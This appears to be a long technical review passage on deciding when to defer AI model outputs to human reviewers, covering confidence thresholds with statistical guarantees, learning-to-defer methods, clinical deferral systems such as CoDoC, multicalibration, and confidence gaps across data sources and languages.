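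Badshah and colleagues found larger gains, but not in every test. They fine-tuned a small add-on to their judge to predict whether its verdicts were right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this raised the share of verdicts they could accept from 4% to 44%, with a permitted error rate of 10%. A simpler probe did worse than plain entropy in some tests, and cut that share from 63% to 14% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Both methods learn from answers labeled right or wrong, so they resemble learning to defer, but neither uses information about who receives the deferred inputs.

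### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose an office tries a threshold on held-out data. The model's score is above it for 1,000 answers, and 10 of those are wrong. The measured error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest rate r at which

P(10 or fewer errors in 1,000 answers, if the true rate is r) ≥ 0.05.

Here r is about 1.7%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The office can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted answers is at most 1.7%.

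The insurer's model is wrong on 4.1% of high-confidence claims. If the insurer checks 1,000 of these claims and finds 41 errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.3%, so it can't promise a rate below 5%. If it checks 2,000 and finds 82 errors, the bound falls to 4.9%.

This reasoning holds for a threshold chosen in advance. An analyst who tries many thresholds and keeps the best needs the same kind of correction as one who searches many slices. With 100 thresholds, each can be allowed only a 0.05% chance of a wrong guarantee, which raises the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 from 1.7% to about 2.5%.

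The correction can greatly reduce coverage. Badshah and colleagues use two thresholds and search over as many as a million pairs when they have 1,000 held-out examples. Correcting for every pair reduced coverage on TriviaQA from 63% to 1% when the permitted error rate was 10%, but only from nearly 100% to 93% when it was 20%. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same inputs. Badshah and colleagues used uncorrected thresholds for their main results. The average error rates they measured stayed within the limits, but the formal guarantee applies only to the corrected version.

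Fixed-sequence testing largely avoids this problem. The analyst lists the thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest and tests them in that order, stopping at the first one whose bound is too high. Each test can use the full 5%, because the guarantee can be wrong only if the first truly bad threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the search stops too early if a strict threshold happens to perform worse than a looser one.

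Poorly ordered scores make such early stops likely, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. They had language models pick the best of several texts and compared the choices with human preferences. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among 5 summaries, the stricter threshold gave lower agreement in 14% of threshold pairs. With 20 summaries, the figure rose to 34%, because the model had to spread its probability over more options. When the model first drew up a shortlist and then chose from it, the figure fell to 4% or less at each step.

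All these bounds assume that future inputs and the held-out ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If the insurer changes its model or starts receiving different claims, it has to measure again. The bound also applies only to the average error rate over everything the model accepts, so an insurer with a valid 5% guarantee can still have a 25% error rate on its accepted photographs.

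### AI judges that escalate

Many recent tests of confidence routing involve AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output in place of human raters. The system accepts the judge's verdict when confidence is high and otherwise escalates the case, usually to a stronger model. Tests of the three systems below show how well confidence identifies doubtful cases, but they don't measure what a human reviewer would then do.

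Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, train a separate confidence score for a judge that compares two texts. They build on simulated annotators, a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues that shows the judge a few past choices by one human rater, asks for its verdict, repeats this for other raters and averages the probabilities. Jin and colleagues instead collect the judge's probability under every subset of each rater's examples and feed the results to a small neural network. With five raters and five examples each, the judge has to run 155 times, once per subset.

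The network learns from pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with the human choice and one where it did not. Training penalizes the network unless it scores the first above the second by some margin. A wide margin separates the two kinds of case more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the margin is adjusted during training. For Mistral-7B, a small judge, the AUROC on AlpacaEval was 0.58 with token probabilities, 0.56 with stated confidence and 0.67 with the trained score.

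They then linked three judges in a chain. Llama3-8B decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which does the same and passes its remaining cases to GPT-OSS-120B. If that model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. The goal was 85% agreement with human choices on the decided cases, guaranteed with 90% confidence, so the system should meet it in at least 900 of 1,000 random splits of the data.

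| Dataset | Simulated annotators: cases decided | Runs that met the goal | Trained score: cases decided | Runs that met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |

The trained score did better on every dataset but fell short of the guaranteed 90% on two. Some misses may be due to chance because each run measured agreement on a limited test set, but an office could hardly rely on a guarantee that holds half the time. Taking confidence at face value was far worse. With GPT-4 as the judge and a threshold of 0.85, the system decided more than 70% of cases on each dataset but never reached 90% on AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF.

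In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a judge model first assesses an answer from its own knowledge. If its entropy is too high, the system searches the web for the question, gives the same judge the top three results, and applies a second threshold to its new assessment. The system flags cases that are still uncertain for human review, but Badshah and colleagues did not have them reviewed and left them out.

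With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a permitted error rate of 20%, the search step raised coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence gave only 7% coverage on HotpotQA. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the system accepted almost nothing on either dataset. The error rates also depend on how answers are graded. Another language model graded them by comparing each one with a reference. In a test with a larger judge and a permitted error rate of 15%, requiring an exact match instead reduced coverage on Natural Questions from 56% to zero.

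The third system has the clearest cost figures. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, against $12 for GPT-6, the model they escalate to. The task was to pick the better answer in each of 1,610 pairs, and they fixed a threshold of 0.9 before seeing this test data. JEV handled 68.5% of the pairs alone, and the 31.5% that were escalated contained 85% of its errors. The combination was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's cost. It could beat GPT-6 because the two models often err on different pairs.

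A stronger model would not necessarily be a better first judge. On RewardBench, which made up most of the test, JEV made 21% of its errors with confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Li and colleagues then ran the system live on 570 pairs from two new sets of difficult questions, where JEV was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. They chose a threshold for each set using 100 labeled pairs and a lower confidence bound on the possible loss of accuracy. The system escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

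Choosing the threshold by measured accuracy alone would have been riskier. In simulations on the earlier data, that method lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of trials, regardless of the number of labels. Using the lower bound reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels, and setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks in the data reduced it to 0.6%. Temperature scaling could not replace local labels. When fitted on a small sample, it improved JEV's probabilities on one benchmark and made them worse on two.

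JEV's confidence is least useful on inputs with misleading features. When both answers in a pair are written in the same style, the AUROC for detecting JEV's errors is 0.84. When the wrong answer is written more elaborately, the AUROC falls to 0.76, and JEV is wrong on 7.9% of the pairs where its confidence is at least 90%. A threshold of 0.99 would make the system match GPT-6 on these pairs, but it would send 76% of them to GPT-6. On general prose with no reference text to check against, JEV's average confidence is 0.91 and the AUROC is 0.50, so no threshold can separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

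## The case for training the router on past errors

Neither the photograph rule nor the confidence threshold accounts for how accurate the reviewer is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma. Suppose the program does badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, patients are better off with the program's uncertain answer. And if the doctor knows some illness very well, the program should hand over those cases even when it is fairly confident.

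Their alternative, learning to defer, takes the doctor's past mistakes into account as well as the program's. They also saw it as a matter of fairness. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should defer fewer of that group's cases.

### The optimal rule when reviewers make mistakes

Chow's rule compares 1 − p, the model's chance of being wrong, with the review cost c. Let h be the probability that the reviewer would be right about the same input. Deferring then costs c for the review plus 1 − h for the reviewer's possible mistake, so it is cheaper when

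1 − p > (1 − h) + c,

which is the same as

h − p > c.

A claim should go to a reviewer when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of the review. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for reviews with no cost in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), and Jitkrittum and colleagues added the cost. If the reviewer is always right, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

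The table shows four invented claims and two reviewers. The generalist is right 95% of the time on every kind of claim. The specialist is right on 99% of web forms and scans but only 58% of photographs.

| Claim | Model's chance of being right (p) | Generalist's advantage (h − p) | Specialist's advantage (h − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Scan | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
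| Second photograph | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| Web form | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With a review cost of 0.05, the generalist should see every claim with p below 0.90, which is an ordinary confidence threshold. The specialist should see the scan and the web form. No confidence threshold could select only those two, because the web form has the highest confidence of the four claims and the first photograph, which the model keeps, has the lowest.

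A threshold can work even when reviewers are better at some inputs than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that it works if ranking inputs by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − h. For example, reviewers may do somewhat worse on hard claims, as long as the model's accuracy falls faster than theirs. A threshold fails on claims so illegible that both the model and the reviewer can only guess. The model's confidence is low on these claims, so the threshold sends them to a reviewer, but the review doesn't improve accuracy.

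Reviewer accuracy can also change which of the insurer's two simple policies removes more errors. With perfect reviewers, deferring all photographs removed 300 errors and deferring all low-confidence claims removed 270. If reviewers were instead right on 80% of photographs and 98% of other claims, they would make 200 errors on the 1,000 photographs, where the model made 300. The photograph policy would then remove only 100 errors, while the confidence policy would remove 214.

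### One-stage training

In practice nobody knows p or h, so the router has to learn from examples which of the two is larger. In one-stage training, a single network learns to answer and to defer at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the list of labels. The insurer's network would have three outputs, "pay", "refuse" and "defer". It would convert these outputs into shares that add up to 1, just as a classifier converts logits into probabilities, and take the action with the largest share.

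Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. For one past claim the loss is

−log(share of the right label) − m × log(share of "defer"),

where m is 1 if the reviewer got that claim right and 0 if not. The first term is the usual one for training a classifier, and it is large when the right label has a small share. The second term is large when "defer" has a small share, but it applies only to claims that the reviewer got right. On those claims the right label and "defer" compete for the same total. On claims that the reviewer got wrong, any share that goes to "defer" is simply lost to the right label.

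Suppose the insurer has many similar claims, of which 60% should be paid and 40% refused, and reviewers are right on 90%. The average loss is lowest when the shares for "pay", "refuse" and "defer" are in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.9, or about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. "Defer" gets the largest share because reviewers are right more often than the network would be if it always chose "pay", so the result matches the optimal rule when reviews are free. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss gives the optimal rule in general, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern. They also tried multiplying the first term of the loss by a weight below 1 on claims that the reviewer gets right, so that training focuses on the claims the reviewer gets wrong.

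Training the model and the router together helps most when the model is simple or the data are scarce, because the model need not learn what the reviewer already does well. Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with training a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then deferring to whichever is more confident. On artificial data with two groups, where the expert was good at one group and the models could only draw straight boundaries, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was about 1 point more accurate on average with the full training set. With 2,000 training images and one of the simulated experts, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

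The proof establishes less about simple models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that losses of this family lack realizable consistency, which means that minimizing the loss may not find a simple classifier and a simple router that together make no errors, even if such a pair exists.

A fair reviewer does not guarantee a fair system either. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, using a classifier that flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer. When the system deferred to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 45 points, and training with their own loss function did not make it significantly smaller.

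### Two-stage training

An insurer that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it. Two-stage training leaves that model unchanged and trains a second one, the router, to predict whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right. One method that Jitkrittum and colleagues studied gives each past input a score of 1 if only the second decision-maker was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 if both or neither were. With the model first and the reviewer second, the average score over similar inputs estimates h − p, the reviewer's chance of being right minus the model's. If the reviewer alone was right on 12 of 100 similar claims and the model alone on 4, the average is 0.08. That exceeds a review cost of 0.05, so such claims should go to the reviewer. If the cost changes, the insurer can move the cut-off without retraining the router.

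Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, approach the same decision less directly. They reweight the past data in two ways, one giving more weight to inputs the model handles well and the other to inputs the expert handles well. The router defers an input if it is more typical of the second version than the first. In their experiments, this method was competitive with standard ones and held up better when they corrupted the data.

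A simpler kind of second model ignores the reviewer and predicts only whether the first model is right. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) tested one on a deliberately weak classifier that was right on 64% of CIFAR-10 images. At 70% coverage, accuracy on the accepted images was 90.9% with the classifier's top probability, 91.5% with the second model and 92.5% with both. The second model improves the confidence score a little, but it can't identify a reviewer who is bad at judging photographs.

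A trained router can take metadata as extra inputs, alongside the claim's content and the model's confidence. The insurer could supply the source, format, phone model, date and name of the reviewer on duty. The router could then learn the photograph rule if past errors support it, or learn to apply the rule only to certain phones.

A test on chest X-rays suggests how well a router can work with such a label alone. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained routers to choose among three options: accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the AI's answer. A small network given only the name of the finding being checked, such as a fracture, out of 14 possible findings, reached 97.5% accuracy. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%.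 Giving the network the image as well reduced its accuracy to 94.4%. A router given only the finding's name must make the same choice for every X-ray checked for that finding, so it amounts to a list of 14 written rules.

In the same test, the usual form of learning to defer, which lacks the third option, did no better than the AI alone. Its best trained router only matched the AI's 92.0%. Routers trained with a formal deferral loss also did worse than the simple network, which learned to predict directly who would be right. The dataset had just 324 images, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite reader. Still, researchers usually simulate the human, and Sun and colleagues describe theirs as the first test of the method on medical images with real radiologists' answers. On two larger datasets, where they simulated the AI, the usual form beat both the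 AI and the radiologists by 1 to 5 points.

### CoDoC and later work in medical imaging

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for diagnostic AI that a hospital can't alter. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. To route a case, CoDoC uses only the AI's score. It estimates from past cases with a known diagnosis how well the AI and the clinicians do at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they do better. It smooths these estimates so that a handful of cases can't decide the outcome. CoDoC usually defers within a band of scores, as a confidence threshold does, but the clinicians' record determines where the band lies.

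In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. On past mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC found as many cancers as this procedure with 25% fewer false positives, and it reduced average readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. On an American dataset with a different AI, CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for radiologists alone. It missed no more cancers and needed 53% fewer readings.

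Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three programs but did not help the two most accurate ones. To find out why, they let the router use up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted these directly to the test data, which would normally inflate the results. Even then, the router barely improved on either program alone, so only a router with information beyond the score could have done much better there.

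All of these results come from replaying historical readings. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests a successor for liver fibrosis in the same way. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the system deferred 36 of 192 patients to radiologists, which made the result correct or closer to the tissue diagnosis for 23 of them. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the model alone and 0.91 for the radiologists alone. At two other hospitals, with 99 and 50 patients, the gains over the better of model and radiologists were 0.01 or less.

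Two later breast-screening studies used simpler routers that did not learn from radiologists' past mistakes. In a Dutch study described in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the AI decided only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists skipped low-risk mammograms and read about a third of the exams. The screening program found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

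### Collecting the reviewers' answers

A trained router needs more data than a threshold does. For each past claim, the insurer must know the right answer and what a reviewer would have decided. Much of this data has to come from an audit sample. Reviewers make mistakes, so someone more reliable, such as a senior adjuster, has to check their answers in that sample.

One way to save on reviews is to collect reviewers' answers for a few inputs and predict the rest. The loss uses only whether the reviewer was right, which is easier to predict than the answer itself. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with 5,000 images that had human labels and 50,000 that did not. They trained a model on the first group to predict human errors, applied it to the second, and then trained the router on both. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a method that uses separately trained confidence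 scores. But it deferred 48% of the images, while the other method deferred 21%, so an office that pays for reviews might well prefer the less accurate system.

A router as simple as CoDoC needs much less data. Its tuning set for the American mammograms contained only 26 cancers. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the answers of many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. A router trained on pooled answers learns about the average reviewer, so it can't exploit what one person does unusually well.

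### Reviewers who change

Reviewers leave, gain experience and get tired, so a router trained on last year's answers may overrate them. Turnover may be the lesser problem, because when Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British readers who were not in its tuning data, it improved on every reader's rate of false positives, false negatives or both.

Fatigue can affect reviewers within a single morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning. They replace h in the optimal rule with a value that changes over time. Their router is a network with memory that takes as one input whether the reviewer was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome.

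Mou and colleagues tested their router on images with simulated reviewers whose accuracy over a session followed that of three real annotators. An ordinary trained router reached 90.4% to 93.9% accuracy, and theirs improved on that by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the reviewer's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

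Most of the improvement came from learning how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding the reviewer's recent results from the router reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Those results were more useful when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but the router gets them only by deferring claims to the reviewer. If it stops sending claims to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers.

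### A fixed number of reviews

If reviews cost nothing, the optimal rule defers every input on which the reviewer is even slightly better than the model, which can be far more than the staff can handle. An insurer that can review only 1,000 claims a day can rank them, as with Chow's rule, but by the estimated h − p, and defer the top 1,000.

Adding the model's uncertainty to a trained router can also reduce the number of reviews. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) did this for the diagnosis of fluid around the lungs in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. The new router deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the original, with the same F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms.

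With several reviewers, sending each claim to whoever is best at it can overload one person. Suppose Ann is right on 99% of scans and 90% of photographs, Ben is right on 95% of scans and 60% of photographs, and each has time for only one claim. If Ann takes the scan and Ben takes the photograph, they can expect 1.59 right answers. If they swap, they can expect 1.85, so the scan should go to Ben even though Ann is better at scans.

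Workload can also change h, because a reviewer who has already seen many claims may be less accurate on the next one. Mou and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that models a reviewer's accuracy as a function of the work done so far. The method learns when to defer under a limit on the total number of deferrals. Such a router may leave a doubtful claim to the model in the morning so that the reviewer is fresh for a harder one in the afternoon.

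## Does the source say anything that confidence does not?

A trained router can take a claim's source as an input alongside its confidence score. But recording and auditing sources costs money, and the insurer gains nothing from it if the score already reflects whatever makes a source difficult. For example, claims with blurred photographs might already get low scores.

Source is redundant if, among inputs with the same confidence, the error rate is the same whatever the source. In symbols,

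P(error | confidence = s, source = g) = P(error | confidence = s)

for every score s and every source g. Photographs can still have more errors overall, as long as they have correspondingly more low scores. The insurer's sources fail this test. Among high-confidence claims, the model is wrong on 1.4% of web forms, 4.7% of scans and 25% of photographs. Among low-confidence claims, the rates are 10%, 40% and 50%.

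To run the test, the insurer draws audit samples of claims with similar scores from two sources and compares their error rates, p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims from each source. About 30 high-confidence claims from each are enough to tell photographs from web forms. Telling scans from web forms takes about 420.

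Sources should be compared only among claims with similar scores. "High confidence" covers everything above the threshold, so if photographs score just above it and web forms score near 1, part of the gap in their error rates comes from the difference in scores. Ranking claims more finely by score would remove that part without any metadata. To account for this, the insurer can compare sources within narrower score bands, or fit a model that predicts errors from the exact score and check whether adding the source improves its predictions on new claims.

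### Ranking the claims by both signals

The insurer can sort its claims into six groups, one for each combination of source and confidence, and defer the groups with the highest error rates first. Its 1,000 reviews then cover the 200 low-confidence photographs, the 300 low-confidence scans and 500 of the 800 high-confidence photographs. These contain 100, 120 and about 125 errors, or about 345 in total. If reviewers are always right, as before, selective risk falls to 3.3%.

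If the model made 40 errors on the high-confidence photographs instead of 200, their error rate would be 5%, below the 10% for low-confidence web forms. The 1,000 claims most worth reviewing would then be exactly the low-confidence ones.

| Policy | Errors caught if 200 confident photographs are wrong | Errors caught if 40 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defer all photographs | 300 | 140 |
| Defer all low-confidence claims | 270 | 270 |
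| Rank by source and confidence | 345 | 270 |

In the second case, the source adds nothing, even though it still fails the redundancy test. Low-confidence scans are wrong four times as often as low-confidence web forms, but reviewers see all of both. If they had time for only 500 claims, ranking by source and confidence would catch 220 errors, compared with 135 from picking 500 low-confidence claims at random.

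With 1,000 reviews, source starts to help once more than 80 of the 800 confident photographs are wrong.

### Multicalibration

A model is calibrated within groups if its confidence matches its accuracy in each group separately. The insurer's model would be calibrated overall if it reported 0.959 for every high-confidence claim, but that is too high for photographs (75% right) and too low for web forms (98.6%). Calibrated within each source, it would report 0.75 for photographs, 0.953 for scans and 0.986 for web forms. If the low-confidence claims were corrected in the same way, an ordinary threshold on the new score would catch the same 345 errors, because the score would already account for the source.

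If a model's confidence is calibrated within each source group, knowing the source adds nothing to the confidence score. The same is true if the model overstates its confidence in the same way for every source.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to many overlapping groups at once and named it multicalibration. The motivation was fairness. If a lender gave everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn away members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration on every sufficiently large subgroup that a chosen family of rules can pick out, such as all subgroups defined by combinations of four attributes.

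Their algorithm looks for a group and a score where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than a tolerance α. It shifts the prediction for those cases and repeats until it finds no more. They proved that the number of labeled examples needed grows at most in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this limit. Halving the smallest group's share nearly triples it, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Small sources are therefore expensive, while a long list of sources is fairly cheap. The correction costs almost nothing in accuracy, and where it changes the predictions a lot, it improves them.

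*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta now uses multicalibration on hundreds of models. The method feeds the original model's prediction and the input's recorded features into a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It repeats this in rounds and stops when results on held-out data no longer improve. Nobody has to list the groups to protect, which Meta's engineers often struggled to do.

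In live comparisons, the method beat Platt scaling, which applies one correction curve to all inputs, on 24 of 27 models. On 120 models on a second platform, the median calibration error fell by 54%. These models predict whether an event will happen, and their median AUROC, which measures how well they rank events above non-events, rose by only 0.17%, though a tenth of them improved by at least 3%. Typical production models may have little room to improve their ranking with features they already use.

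*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of how an overall average can hide miscalibration. A language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems could be perfectly calibrated overall while its confidence is too low for the capitals and too high for the citations. Questions typed into a chat window rarely come with useful metadata, so the paper groups them by clustering similar questions and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one.

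### Questions from other datasets

Kamath and colleagues showed that the same confidence can correspond to different accuracy depending on a question's source. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets. When the model's top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% on the others. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but it fell less than its accuracy.

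Deferring every question from outside SQuAD would have wasted reviews on correct answers. The model correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions and 40% to 48% of questions from four of the other datasets. Its accuracy was as low as 18% only on SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with snippets of web pages.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether a question-answering model's answers were right. The calibrator was a random forest that used the first model's five highest probabilities, the length of its answer and the length of the passage. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, then tested it on a mixture that included a third. They averaged the results over all 20 pairings of the second and third datasets.

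| Router | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| The same calibrator without passage length | 51.7% |
| The same calibrator without any probabilities | 24.6% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% |

Passage length is a crude sign of source, since some datasets have much longer passages than others. It accounted for 4.3 points of coverage, more than half of the calibrator's gain over the top probability. Longer passages also contain more possible wrong answers, so not all of this came from identifying the dataset. Without the probabilities, the calibrator did far worse than the top probability alone, so crude metadata could not replace confidence.

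The advantage almost disappeared when all or none of the test questions came from SQuAD. The top probability ranked questions reasonably well within one source but failed on the mixture, because it ranked unfamiliar questions too high relative to familiar ones. An insurer with a single channel would therefore have less use for a source label than one with three.

Some of the errors also came from the grading. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the calibrator was confident in an answer that had been graded wrong. In 62 of them, the answer was an acceptable alternative or differed from the reference only slightly in which words it included.

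### Recent language models

Tests across languages show that the gap persists in large language models, even though they train on far more varied text than BERT did. The direction of the gap depends on the task.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three commercial services that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They gave each service 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its probabilities were 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English request would have avoided review.

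When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared the confidence threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests without review, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. The answers it accepted were rarely wrong in any language. So language carried information beyond confidence, but sending all Swahili requests to a person would have added more unnecessary reviews. The threshold was already sending 32% of all Swahili requests to review unnecessarily, compared with 22% of English ones.

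The usual measure of calibration error did not reveal this. For gpt-6-luna, calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the English value, while coverage differed from English by up to 32 points.

*XDecideBench* (2026) set each model's threshold for a 5% error rate in English and applied it to other languages. On XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate on accepted answers rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French for the six models it could assess, and higher still in languages with less text on the web. On the voice-assistant requests, an easier task, the same procedure kept error rates near 5% but cut coverage, which is less dangerous. JEV, the commercial judge, accepted 47% of English requests and 11% of Swahili ones. An office therefore can't assume that what it knows about a source on one task holds for another.

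A source label is less useful when confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones within that source. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate in an African language as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%.

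Recalibrating each language separately reduced the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but left that coverage unchanged because it did not reorder the answers within a language. A router that takes the language as an input can learn to give the score less weight, but it still can't identify which answers are right. A separate threshold for the language then sends nearly every answer to a person, which makes it effectively a provenance rule.

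Grimbly also asked whether the problem was the confidence itself or the difficulty of the questions. On the hardest English questions, chosen so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, confidence ranked answers about as badly as it did in those languages. When he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the comparison could not show which explanation was right. The cause matters more for fixing the model than for routing, where the size of the gap is more important.

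Results across subject areas are more mixed. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B was more confident in the areas where it was more accurate, but that pooling all areas hid poor calibration in the hard ones. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), five models became less accurate as questions became more specialized, but the best confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well throughout. This suggests that an office working in one specialized area can still use confidence to choose which answers to review. The subject area still adds information when an office handles several, because two areas can have the same AUROC even if a score of 0.8 means 90% accuracy in one and 60% in the other.

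The training method also affects how well calibration carries over to a new domain. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) took models trained to state their confidence in mathematics or code and tested them on the other domain without adapting them. One training method stayed ahead in calibration, while another that had matched it on one measure in code no longer did so after the switch.

### Groups where higher confidence means more errors

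In all these cases, a higher score still meant a better chance of being right, even if the chance varied by source. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found groups for which a higher score meant a lower chance of being right.

They chose five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, a model looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model learns to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis. The other datasets cover hair color in portraits, toxic comments, waterbirds photographed against land or water, and pairs of sentences.

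Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five. For the worst group in each dataset, the results differed:

- On the portraits, accuracy fell steadily as the threshold rose.
- On the X-rays, bird photographs and comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, while the second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

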